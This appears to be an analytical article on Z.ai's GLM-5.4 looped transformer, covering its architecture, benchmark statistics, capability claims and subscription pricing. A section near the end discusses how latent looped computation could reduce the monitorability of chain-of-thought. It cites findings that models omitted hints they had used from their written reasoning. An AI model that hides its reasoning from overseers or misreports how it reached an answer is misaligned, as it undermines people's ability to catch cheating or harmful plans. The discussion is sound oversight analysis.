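GLM-5 scored 50 on version 4.0, up from GLM-4.7's 42, and was the first open-weights model to score that high. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which replaced several tests with harder ones and gave more weight to work as an agent. The three-point gap between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 is therefore almost useless for measuring how much Z.ai's models improved from February to June. The seven-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is meaningful because Artificial Analysis compared the two directly in August, in a post quoted in Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. GLM-5.3 was then level with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and three points behind Anthropic's Opus 5.

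Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out at the end of October. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). GLM-5.3's score at maximum effort fell from 60 to 32 although the model had not changed, probably because the tests were harder. Artificial Analysis had already moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in version 4.3 of the index, which it presented as a step towards version 5, and GLM-5.3 had done far worse on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than on 2.1.

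On version 5, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Artificial Analysis reported that even Muse Ember, a low-cost model Meta released in November, scored 36. GLM-5.3 had been among the best open-weights models in August, but by November Z.ai was well behind.

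## How GLM-5 was turned into a looped model

To make GLM-5.4, Z.ai took the GLM-5 base model, changed the route that tokens take through it, and continued training. According to *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (Faisal, 2026), the model runs 28 of its 78 layers twice and the rest once.

### One token, 106 layer runs

In GLM-5, the hidden state of the word "it" in the earlier example, "The kettle whistled because it was hot", is a list of 6,144 numbers, according to a copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Both models pass the list through layers 1 to 26 and then layers 27 to 54. GLM-5 then sends the result to layer 55, while GLM-5.4 runs it through layers 27 to 54 again, with the same parameters, before sending it through the last 24 layers.

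| Layers | Stored layers | Passes | Layer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| 27–54 | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| 55–78 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 78 | | 106 |

GLM-5 does 40 billion multiplications per token. The 28 extra runs add about 14 billion, or 36%, so GLM-5.4 needs roughly as much computation per token as a model with 54 billion active parameters.

This is an estimate, because some layers take more compute than others. In the first three, the feed-forward network has an inner width of 12,288 numbers, according to the *GLM-5* report. In the mixture-of-experts layers, each token uses eight experts picked by the router and a ninth that every token uses. Each expert has a width of 2,048, for a total of 18,432. The repeated block contains only mixture-of-experts layers, so the second pass takes slightly more compute than estimated, but the difference is less than 1%.

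A token can use different experts on each pass, because the router works from the hidden state, which the first pass has changed. If the number of different experts rose as little as in Chen and colleagues' small looped models, a token in GLM-5.4 would use about 42 billion different parameters, slightly more than GLM-5's official 40 billion.

The repeated block holds about 275 billion parameters, since nearly all of GLM-5's 744 billion are in the mixture-of-experts layers. An ordinary model with 28 more of these layers would have to store another 275 billion, or 275 gigabytes at one byte each. The loop saves that memory but not time. A chip's fast internal memory is far too small to hold the block, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for the second pass. They also have to exchange data about the experts 28 more times per token.

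### How the gates limit each pass

Each layer adds something to the hidden state, and after 28 layers these additions can be large. Suppose one of the hidden state's 6,144 numbers is 4 after layer 26, and layers 27 to 54 together add half of whatever they receive. In GLM-5 the number would be 6 when it reached layer 55, which was trained on numbers of about that size. A second pass through those layers would raise it to 9.

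Z.ai ran into this problem, according to Maier. When the second pass overwrote the hidden state with its result, the numbers grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in their training. A transformer layer normally rescales its input to a standard size, so layer 55 could still process the larger numbers. But its output would be the usual size, and would therefore make up a smaller share of a hidden state that had grown by half.

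Z.ai's remedy is a gate, a learned number that sets how much of the block's update the model writes into the hidden state. TMTPost's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考* gives its name as "Damp Gate". The following formula is a reconstruction from published descriptions and may differ from Z.ai's own:

h_t = h_{t−1} + g_t · U(h_{t−1}), for t = 1 and 2

g_t = σ(w_t · h_{t−1} + b_t)

Here h_0 is the hidden state after layer 26, h_1 is the state after the first pass, and h_2 is the state that goes on to layer 55. U is the total that layers 27 to 54 would add to the state they receive. The gate g_t is a number between 0 and 1. To calculate it, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state and a learned vector w_t, adds a learned number b_t, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number into that range. Each pass has its own w_t and b_t, and the gate also depends on the hidden state, so every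 token gets its own gate on each pass. Z.ai could instead have used a separate gate for each of the 6,144 numbers in the hidden state.

In the example, a gate of 0.2 on the first pass changes the 4 to 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. A fully open gate on the second pass then gives 4.4 + 2.2 = 6.6. Layer 55 was trained to receive 6, and 6.6 is much closer to that than 9 is.

*GLM-5.4 Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) mentions gates only on the second pass, but Maier and Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026) both report independent gates for each token and each pass. Le Fil IA is a French news site written by AI agents, so its article is not strong evidence by itself, but the behavior Z.ai reports also requires a gate on the first pass.

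After training, the gates let the first pass write only part of its update, while the second writes all of it. The first pass writes more on harder tokens. Z.ai interprets this as the first pass building up context for the second to refine. TMTPost compares it to revising a draft.

The reconstructed formula suggests a simpler reason for the pattern. If the first gate were 0 and the second were 1, the first pass would change nothing and the second would do what GLM-5 does. A small first gate therefore keeps the model close to GLM-5. On the second pass, layer 27 receives an input that resembles the output of layer 26, and layer 55 receives the result of about one full update. On a hard token the model moves further from GLM-5. With a first gate of 0.6, the number in the example would reach 7.8, so the later layers would still have to adapt during continued training.

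It also follows that the first pass changes many easy tokens very little, although it uses as much computation on them as on hard ones. That computation still has some use, because the first pass also produces the keys and values that later tokens attend to.

These gates protect less against runaway growth in the hidden state than the formula in Parcae, the looped model by Prairie and colleagues. Parcae shrinks the old state by some factor on every pass, which prevents runaway growth for any number of passes. In the reconstruction above, the old state stays at full size and the gate only limits what the block adds to it. That is enough for two passes, but the state could still grow over ten.

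### One cache for both passes

A simple loop would store a second set of keys and values for the second pass, but only for the 28 repeated layers. Maier therefore overstates the problem by writing that this doubles memory use, as does TMTPost by saying that the doubling would be unworkable for a 750-billion-parameter model.

The actual amount follows from GLM-5's cache, which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At one byte per number, and if GLM-5.4 has kept this size, a million tokens would need:

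| Part of the cache | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One set of entries for all 78 layers | 78 × 576 × 1,000,000 | 44.9 GB |
| A separate set for the second pass | 28 × 576 × 1,000,000 | 16.1 GB |
| A 128-token window for the second pass | 28 × 576 × 128 | 0.002 GB |

With a separate set, the cache would grow by 36%, from about 45 to 61 gigabytes. If Z.ai stores each number in two bytes, these cache sizes double. An extra 16 gigabytes is small next to the 750 gigabytes of parameters, but all users share the parameters, while each conversation needs its own cache. For twenty conversations of a million tokens each, the extra memory would total 320 gigabytes.

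GLM-5.4 avoids nearly all of this. On the second pass, the model reads the entries it selected for each token on the first pass, and it keeps new entries only for the most recent 128 tokens. These new entries take up about two megabytes, however long the text is.

Suppose the model is writing line 40,000 of a program and needs a function from line 200. If the indexer selected that function on the first pass, the second pass can use it too, but only in the form the first pass gave it. For the last 128 tokens, or about 13 lines of code, the second pass can also use the refined versions. LoopCoder combined the two kinds of entry in a similar way, but didn't limit the refined ones to a short window.

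Because of the window, the second pass can't directly use refined versions of distant tokens, but information can still move from window to window. In each layer, a token can receive information from up to 127 tokens back, and those tokens have already received some from further back. Over 28 layers, this adds up to about 3,500 tokens. Layers 55 to 78 also compute their own keys and values from the second pass's output hidden states, so they can use refined versions of all earlier tokens.

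The small updates in the first pass probably help as well. If a token's hidden state changes little on the first pass, the keys and values that the second pass would compute for it are similar to those already in the cache, at least in the early layers of the block. The gates and the shared cache would then work better together than either would alone. This applies less to hard tokens, because the first pass changes their hidden states more.

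Z.ai had good reason not to rely on a window alone. According to the *GLM-5* report, it had earlier tested windows on an older 40-layer model, GLM-9B, by limiting attention in half of the layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The model's score at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, fell from 75.3 to 6.5. After continued training on 190 billion tokens, the modified model still scored only 44.9.

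Those layers had no access to anything outside the window, whereas GLM-5.4's second pass can attend to distant tokens through the first pass's entries. The experiment shows that continued training can't repair every change to a trained model, but it doesn't show how well GLM-5.4's method works.

It also showed that the choice of layers matters a great deal. When Z.ai used a search to decide which half of GLM-9B's layers would get windows, the untrained model scored 54.0 instead of 6.5. Layers with the same structure can have different functions, so the choice of which layers to repeat may matter too. GLM-5.4's block is near the middle of the network, with 26 layers before it and 24 after it.

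### Reusing the choice of earlier tokens

GLM-5.4 runs the indexer, which selects the earlier tokens to attend to, only on the first pass and reuses its selection on the second. According to Maier, Z.ai says this performs almost identically to running the indexer on both passes.

The saving is negligible in a short text but large in a long one, because the indexer's work grows with the number of earlier tokens. The next table gives estimates for the millionth token of a text, in billions of multiplications, assuming that GLM-5.4 has kept IndexShare, the GLM-5.2 method in which four neighboring layers share one selection.

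| Work | Without a loop | Second pass, reusing the selection | Second pass, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Indexer | 80 | 0 | 28.7 |
| Main attention | 11 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total | 131 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

Selecting again would therefore take about twice as much computation as running all the parameters of the 28 layers. With reuse, the second pass adds only 14% to the computation for the millionth token, compared with 36% in a short text, so the loop adds relatively little computation in long programming sessions. Reuse also saves some memory, because the indexer has its own cache. A second selection would need to cache another 128 numbers per token in each of about seven layers, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens.

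The two selections would plausibly be nearly the same, since even neighboring layers mostly select the same tokens, and a first pass that makes only small updates leaves the hidden state close to where it started.

Reuse could still do harm when the result of the first pass determines what the model should look up next. In a large project, a line might call a function whose behavior depends on a setting in another file. The model would need to read the function before looking for the setting, but layer 27 would have made its selection by then, and the second pass has to reuse that selection.

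Later layers in the block select later, so one of them may already have found the setting, and layers 55 to 78 select again in any case. But an average over many tests could hide occasional failures of this kind. Comparing the two methods on questions that require several lookups across a very long text would be a useful check.

### Why Z.ai converted a trained model

According to Maier and Le Fil IA, Z.ai says it started from GLM-5 because looped models trained from scratch have lagged behind ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. This is true of the dense models that Schwethelm and colleagues tested, but not of the mixture-of-experts models in the *SMELT* study, which were also looped from the start. Z.ai's reason is therefore too broad as a general rule, and it is weakest for mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-5.4.

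Cost is a stronger reason, because Z.ai had already trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training a looped model of the same size from scratch on the same data would have taken about 36% more computation than GLM-5, and Z.ai would have had to pay for all of it. In its experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, the looped version needed only about 10% more training computation in total than the version without a loop.

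If that share also holds for the flagship, the conversion took about a fourteenth as much computation as training from scratch. Each token takes 36% more computation in the looped model, so the conversion would have used roughly two trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as Z.ai used to add sparse attention to GLM-5.

A loop probably needs more training than sparse attention because existing parameters have to work in a second pass as well as the first. In each training step, each pass produces a correction to the parameters in layers 27 to 54, and the training program adds the two corrections. If the first pass calls for raising a parameter by 0.02 and the second for lowering it by 0.01, the parameter rises by 0.01. Training has to find values that work for both passes, while the gates learn how much effect each pass should have.

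Starting from a trained model makes this easier. The layers can already process language and code, so continued training only has to adapt them to working in a loop. LoopCoder's developers had seen training become unstable when a model had to learn both at once. A developer can also start with the first gate almost closed and the second almost fully open, so the looped model initially behaves almost like the original. Training can then open the first gate wherever that improves predictions. Few other changes to a trained model can be introduced this gradually. When Z.ai added windows to half of GLM-9B's layers, for example, the model immediately got worse.

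Z.ai had also gained experience with conversions when it added sparse attention, a change it first tested on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. When Z.ai had trained only the new indexer and kept the old parameters fixed, the model scored 71.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, down from 79.2 before the change. After Z.ai trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.35 points, and the converted model scored slightly higher than the original at three shorter lengths. Z.ai also tested the loop on smaller models, with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters, as well as at 750 billion.

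TMTPost considers this the first demonstration that a loop is feasible at 750 billion parameters. That is fair insofar as Z.ai trained such a model and now offers it to customers. But Z.ai published scores only for the 30-billion-parameter version, so outsiders can't tell whether the loop's benefit grows or shrinks as models get larger.

Z.ai converted the base model, so the loop was in place before post-training, as LoopCoder's developers recommend. A model that had already learned to reason with 78 layer runs per token would have to adjust if a developer added 28 more.

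### Letting the number of passes vary

GLM-5.4 makes two passes for every token, even a closing bracket that it could predict almost perfectly with one. Z.ai plans to let the number vary in a later version, so that harder tokens get more passes. If the hardest 30% of tokens got three passes and the rest got one, the average would be 1.6, and the model would need about 95 layer runs per token instead of 106.

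The existing gates could help identify those tokens. The first gate opens wider on hard tokens, so its value gives some indication of difficulty. In the reconstructed formula, the model calculates each gate from the hidden state before the pass starts, which takes only 6,144 multiplications. The gate could therefore be used to decide whether to make another pass before the model performs the 14 billion multiplications that pass requires. But the Universal Transformer's stopping mechanism worked poorly on problems harder than those in training, and the gates might too.

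Additional passes would take little memory, because with the shared cache each one needs only its own two-megabyte window. Computation is more of a limit. A third pass for every token would bring the total to 134 layer runs, 72% more than in GLM-5, and most studies of looped models find that each additional pass improves the model less than the one before.

Training would also have to change, because GLM-5.4's last 24 layers have been trained only on the result of two passes. Z.ai would probably need to vary the number of passes during training, as Huginn's developers did, and keep the hidden state from growing again on the third or fourth pass. The selection of earlier tokens would be a concern too, because by the fourth pass it would be three passes out of date.

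A token that stops after one pass also has no second-pass entries for the next 127 tokens to use, though the model could use its first-pass entries instead. Stopping early also complicates batching. To use chips efficiently, a provider runs tokens from many users through each layer together. If some leave the loop after one pass and others stay for three, the server has to keep regrouping them or leave part of its capacity idle, which could cancel much of the saving.

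## The 30-billion-parameter experiment and the claim of 2–3-trillion-parameter quality

Z.ai's only controlled evidence for the loop comes from a pair of much smaller models with 30 billion parameters each. Both have the same architecture as the GLM-5 base model, but only one runs a block of its layers twice. 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, reports that Z.ai gave the looped model about 10% more training computation. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Maier lists their scores (in percent):

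| Test | Without the loop | With the loop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

AIME25 consists of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. AA-LCR tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, which total about 100,000 tokens per question. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and engineering. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about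 the form of its answer, such as how often to use a certain word.

None of the five tests measures coding, which is odd given that Z.ai sells GLM-5.4 mainly to programmers. TMTPost lists coding among the tasks that benefit most from the loop, but the experiment provides no data on that.

### How much of the gain could be chance

On AIME25, the looped model solved an average of 9.1 of the 30 problems and the other model solved 5.75. The fractions mean that Z.ai averaged several attempts at each problem. The smallest number of attempts that fits both scores is eight, with 73 and 46 correct answers out of 240. On GPQA-Diamond, the averages are 111.4 and 94.2 of the 198 questions, which fits five attempts at each question.

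A gain of three or four problems could be luck. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). It is 8.4 and 7.2 points for the two AIME25 scores, and about 11 points for the difference between them. The gain is therefore only about as large as its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 33.

That calculation overstates the uncertainty because it treats each model as having made one attempt at its own random set of problems. Both models made several attempts at the same 30. For these particular problems, only the attempts vary by chance, and averaging eight of them cuts the standard error to at most 3.9 points. The interval then runs from about 4 to 19 points. The looped model is therefore very probably better at these 30 problems, but they are too few to predict its lead on next year's exam.

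The next table gives both estimates for each test, in points, assuming that Z.ai used the full tests and made three attempts per question on AA-LCR, one on MMLU-Pro and five on IFBench. These are the smallest numbers of attempts that fit the scores.

| Test | Gain | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
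| AA-LCR | 7.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| IFBench | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

A gain of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. By that rule, the gain on MMLU-Pro is the best established because the test has so many questions, even though the gain is one of the smallest. The gain on IFBench could easily be chance.

The 7.3-point gain on AA-LCR is borderline but probably real. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measured the noise directly on a 25-question version of the benchmark. The average 95% interval was ±4.7 points with 10 attempts per question and ±2.6 with 25. Z.ai's scores are consistent with 300 attempts in total, slightly more than the 250 behind the ±4.7 interval. That suggests a margin of about ±4.3 points for each score and ±6 for the difference.

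These estimates don't account for random variation between training runs. Two runs of the same model can produce different scores just because the training text was in a different order, and Z.ai published results for only one pair of models. Still, all five scores rose, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the two models were equally good and the tests were independent.

### Whether the loop caused the improvement

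TMTPost sees a clear pattern in the scores, with the loop helping more on tasks that need longer chains of reasoning. The gains in points fit this fairly well, but a model that already gets 72% right has less room to improve than one that gets 19%. The loop's effect is more even when measured as the share of wrong answers it corrected: 14% on AIME25, 17% on GPQA-Diamond, 12% on both AA-LCR and MMLU-Pro, and 7% on IFBench. By this measure, the loop helped about as much on a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) as on a long-context one (AA-LCR). This experiment is therefore weak evidence that looping especially helps long reasoning, though other studies of looped models also suggest that it does.

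The unequal training is a bigger problem. The looped model used 10% more computation, and neither Maier nor 송 specifies where the extra came from. If both models trained on the same text, all of it came from running layers twice. A loop that covers the same share of layers as GLM-5.4's adds 36% more computation per token, so Z.ai would have switched it on for the last 28% of training. Alternatively, the looped model may have trained on about 7% more text.

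The experiment is a fair test of what a loop adds to a model of fixed size if both models were trained on the same text. If the looped model saw more text, some of the gain may have come from the extra training. The amount alone would matter little, since 10% more text lowers the data-dependent part of a model's loss by only about 3% under typical scaling laws. But developers often save their best mathematical and scientific material for the end of training, and more of it could raise AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond scores considerably.

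Z.ai could separate the effect of the loop from that of the extra training by continuing to train the ordinary model on the same text, without a loop, until it had used as much computation as the looped one. If the ordinary model then scored 20% on AIME25, most of the looped model's improvement would be due to the loop, whereas a score of 28% would mean that most of it came from the extra training.

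Even in that comparison, the looped model would use more computation for each token it generates. LoopCoder's comparison with DenseCoder probably had the same problem. *SMELT* is still the best evidence that looping can work better than spending the same computation on more layers.

### From 30 billion parameters to 2–3 trillion

Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters goes much further than the 30-billion-parameter experiment. The company repeated the claim on 2 December, when it opened the public API at the same price as for the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

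The 30-billion-parameter experiment gives some support to the idea that the loop helps GLM-5.4. The looped model did better than the other on mathematics, science and long documents, roughly as one would expect from a model that computes more per token. Both models had the same number of parameters, so storage capacity can't explain the difference. The experiment also used the architecture of GLM-5.4's base model. It would be surprising if the whole advantage vanished at 750 billion parameters.

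The 30-billion-parameter experiment found that a looped model did better than the same model without a loop. The claim of 2–3-trillion-parameter quality is much stronger, because it means that GLM-5.4 matches ordinary models 2.7 to 4 times its size. To support that claim at the smaller scale, a looped model with 30 billion parameters would have to match an ordinary one with 80 to 120 billion, and Z.ai has published no such comparison. Without scores from larger ordinary models, there is no way to tell whether the eleven-point gain on AIME25 is equivalent to doubling the model's size or increasing it tenfold.

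Z.ai may already have the data for a better test. It tested the loop at four sizes, and the smallest two, 1 and 4 billion parameters, differ by the same factor of four as in its boldest claim. If Z.ai also trained ordinary versions, it could compare the looped 1-billion-parameter model with the ordinary 4-billion-parameter one. Scores at the other sizes would also show whether the 30-billion-parameter result is typical or the best of the four.

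The test models' low scores are another reason for caution. According to Z.ai, its finished model of about the same size, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 91.6% on AIME25, while the looped test model scored 30.42%. Both test models had probably received only brief post-training. Full post-training might teach an ordinary model much of what the loop added, or it might make better use of the loop, and this experiment can't show which.

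Models that already score high also have less room to improve. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 89% on GPQA-Diamond and 71% on AA-LCR in June. If a loop corrected the same share of GLM-5.2's errors as it did of the small model's, GPQA-Diamond would rise by less than two points, or about four questions, and AA-LCR by about three and a half points. Gains of that size would be useful, but they could not show that a model performs as well as others three or four times as large.

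The only result Z.ai has published for the flagship, a chart of wins and losses against GLM-5.3, does not support the claim either, because the two models are the same size. There is no comparison yet between GLM-5.4 and any model with two or three trillion parameters under the same conditions. The claim could be true, but Z.ai's published evidence does not come close to establishing it.

### What would make the claim testable

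Testing the claim would require comparing GLM-5.4 with named models, because parameter count does not determine quality. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 are the same size, but Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.2 11 points higher on the same version of its Intelligence Index. Three-trillion-parameter models must vary at least as much, since they come from different companies with different data, so GLM-5.4 could easily match a poor one without matching a good one.

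Beating another company's larger model would matter to buyers, but it would be weak evidence that the loop helped, because better training data could have the same effect. To measure the loop's contribution, Z.ai would have to compare GLM-5.4 with an unlooped GLM model of two or three trillion parameters trained on similar data. The planned GLM-5.5 could be used for this comparison if it has no loop. If it does, the comparison will have to use smaller models.

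The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models, because Chen and colleagues' looped model nearly matched a larger one on reasoning but not on general knowledge. None of the five tests in Z.ai's experiment measures factual recall alone. MMLU-Pro comes closest, but many of its questions also require calculation or argument. To support "comparable intelligence", Z.ai would therefore have to report separate results for knowledge and reasoning, or limit the claim to reasoning.

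Version 5 of the Intelligence Index would be a reasonable place to start. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of it on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train on. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalizes made-up answers, makes up 15% of the index. Half the questions in another component, HLE-Diamond, are also about knowledge. No independent evaluation of GLM-5.4 had appeared when 송 wrote on 25 November.

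Testers would also have to decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as comparable. Finding no significant difference would not show that the models are comparable, because a small test can miss even a large difference. On a 30-question exam, two models could be 20 points apart without reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance. Showing with 95% confidence that two models near 50% are within two points of each other takes about 4,800 questions, even if their measured scores are identical. A five-point margin takes about 770. Giving both models the same questions several times would reduce these numbers.

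Finally, the comparison should fix how many tokens the models may generate before answering, or at least report the number. A smaller model that generates four times as many tokens may match a larger one on accuracy, but few users would consider them equivalent.

### Shorter written reasoning

In the experiment, the looped model also wrote 14.9% less on MMLU-Pro, 11.7% less on GPQA-Diamond and 2% less on AIME25, according to 송. Most of the cut came from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Z.ai says this is because some of the reasoning moved from the text into the second pass. Willison notes that Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar claim about Inkling 2 Mini.

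This is plausible, because a model that can work through two steps of an argument before it writes the next word may not need to write down what connects them. But an answer with fewer tokens can still take more computation. If the small model's loop adds 36% more computation per token, as GLM-5.4's does, then an MMLU-Pro answer with 14.9% fewer tokens takes about 16% more computation, and an AIME25 answer takes 33% more. Users who pay by the token would save money, but the company running the model would do more computation per answer.

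The pattern across tests does not fit Z.ai's explanation very well. AIME25 had the largest gain in accuracy and almost no reduction in length, while MMLU-Pro had a small gain and the largest reduction. Perhaps the looped model used its extra computation to shorten easy answers and to get further on hard ones. That would be a sensible use of computation, but it would mean that the loop replaced less written reasoning on the problems that needed more of it.

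Some of the reduction in length may come from getting more answers right, since models often write longest on problems they can't solve. If a correct answer takes 8,000 tokens and a wrong one 16,000, the improvement on GPQA-Diamond would by itself cut the average length by 5.7%, about half the reduction Z.ai measured. On AIME25 the cut would be 6.2%, more than the actual 2%. On MMLU-Pro it would be 2.6%, so most of the reduction there would need another cause.

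That cause could be extra training, as Maier points out. A model that trains longer may learn to reason more concisely with or without a loop, especially if the additional text contains short, clean solutions. The same control, an ordinary model with matching extra training, would help here. If its answers also shrank by 15%, there would be no reason to think any reasoning had moved into the loop.

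### What this means for people who read the reasoning

Developers and safety researchers read the chain of thought to find out how a model reached an answer, and sometimes to catch it cheating or planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. In an ordinary transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. The last layer's results can get back to the first layer only if the model writes them down as tokens. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where people can read it. The paper warns that models which reason in their hidden states could lose this advantage.

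A loop sends the output of a later layer directly back to an earlier one, without the model having to write it as text first. GLM-5.4 does this only once per token, so it performs 106 successive layer runs per token, only 15% more than GLM-4.5, a 2025 model without a loop. A solution that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning involves more than a million successive layer runs, but the model still has to write a token after every 106 of them.

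A model is therefore unlikely to hide a long plan in two passes. It could hide a short step, such as a quick guess at what the user wants to hear, but so could an ordinary model. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Neither model is looped, and these omissions seem a larger problem than a 2 to 15% reduction in length.

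If GLM-5.4 ran its block 32 times, the average number in Huginn's training, each token would go through 946 layer runs, twelve times as many as in GLM-5, and the model could do much more reasoning between words. Z.ai plans to move in that direction by giving harder tokens more passes. This would add computation that the model doesn't write out at the points where a reader most wants an explanation.

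Reading the hidden states instead is difficult. Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tried it on Huginn by translating the hidden state at different points in the loop into the words it most resembled. They found little sign of intermediate results appearing in order, as in a written solution, and what they decoded changed sharply from one layer of the block to the next. Huginn may not reason step by step in its loop, or the method may be unable to detect it. With only two passes there is less to decode, and the results in *SMELT* suggest that the second pass mostly refines the first instead of adding a new step of reasoning.

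Z.ai could measure the effect on readability by repeating Anthropic's experiment on its own two 30-billion-parameter models. If the looped one mentioned the hints less often, the loop or the extra training would have made its written reasoning less informative, whatever its length. Outsiders may soon be able to study the flagship too. ModelIndex's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price list dated 3 December, describes GLM-5.4 as open-weights. If that is right, researchers can compare its hidden states after the first and second passes and check how much of the change appears in the text.

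## The release in stages, from the Coding Plan to the public API

Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its Coding Plan on 23 November. Nine days later it opened the public API, which lets other companies' software call the model. It has not set a date for releasing the weights. When it released GLM-5.3 in August, it opened subscription and API access together and delayed only the weights.

### What subscribers get for their money

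The Coding Plan dates from 2025, when GLM-4.5 was Z.ai's main model. Subscribers pay a fixed fee to use GLM models in programming tools such as Claude Code, Cline and OpenCode. In August, prices ran from $18 a month for the Lite tier to $168 for Max, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai caps each subscriber's use over five hours and over a week. Its documentation page *Overview* gave these limits shortly before GLM-5.4 came out:

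| Tier | Credits per five hours | Credits per week | GLM-5.3 tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 2,000 | 10,000 | 48–97 million |
| Pro | 12,000 | 60,000 | 290–580 million |
| Max | 28,000 | 140,000 | 676–1,352 million |

During peak hours, from 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time on weekdays, GLM-5.3 costs 2,400 credits per million tokens of output, 690 per million tokens of new input, and 170 per million tokens of cached input, which is text the server has already processed and kept in memory. Z.ai charges half at all other times. The peak falls in the middle of the night in New York, so most American users rarely pay the full rate.

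The token figures in the table assume that 95% of the input comes from the cache and, judging by the rates, that only about 0.5% of all tokens are output. A model that reasons at length will use up the credits sooner.

### Higher prices and tighter limits

The plan used to be much cheaper. When GLM-5 came out in February, prices ranged from $27 a quarter for Lite to $216 for Max, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI. TechRounder, a technology website, later listed Lite at $48.60 a quarter, an increase of 80%. Max had worked out to $72 a month when paid quarterly, but by July its monthly price was $160, according to the website Amplifying. Customers in China pay less. BigModel, Z.ai's Chinese developer platform, listed Lite at 49 yuan a month in July, or about $7.

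The oldest plans had no weekly limit, and Z.ai stopped renewing them on 30 April. The next version, V2, limited the number of prompts. A Lite subscriber could send about 80 every five hours and 400 a week, and Z.ai expected each prompt to trigger 15 to 20 model calls. GLM-5.2 used up the quota three times as fast in peak hours, so a subscriber who used it only then could send about 133 prompts a week.

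On 30 July, Z.ai switched new customers to credits. Its *Plan Update Announcement* presents the change as a way to make usage more transparent. The change probably also protected the company from expensive prompts. GLM-5.2 had just raised the context window to a million tokens, and until the switch, a prompt that made the model read a whole code base counted the same as a short question.

The switch to credits also seems to have raised the effective price of usage. Z.ai had estimated that a V2 quota was worth 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices. Under the credit system, it advertises savings of up to 92% against the API, which makes the usage worth at most 12.5 times the fee. Both figures are the company's own estimates.

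Z.ai says it sets limits "to manage resources and ensure fair access for all users". 송 reports that the company told customers to expect up to 200 tokens a second from GLM-5.4 at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak times, which also suggests that computing power is short. Charging double in the afternoon encourages customers to do less urgent work at other times.

### The rollout on 23 November

On the day of the rollout, Z.ai raised the GLM-5.4 allowance to 1.5 times the usual level for the V2, V3 and team plans, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). V3 appears to be the credit-based plan. Subscribers still on the oldest plans got the model without the extra allowance.

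If the bonus applies to credits, a Lite subscriber who uses only GLM-5.4 would have 15,000 credits a week instead of 10,000. The plan's maximum value would rise from 12.5 to about 19 times the fee, back within the range Z.ai gave for V2. That would be generous, given that GLM-5.4 needs about 36% more computation per token than GLM-5.3 on short texts.

Subscribers select the model by entering "glm-5.4" in their programming tool. In Claude Code, entering "glm-5.4[1m]" selects the million-token window. The model also appeared the same day in Z.ai's programming environment, ZCode, and in three tools from much larger Chinese companies that develop competing models: ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's WorkBuddy and Alibaba's Qoder. ByteDance also added GLM-5.4 to the work version of its Doubao assistant before the API opened.

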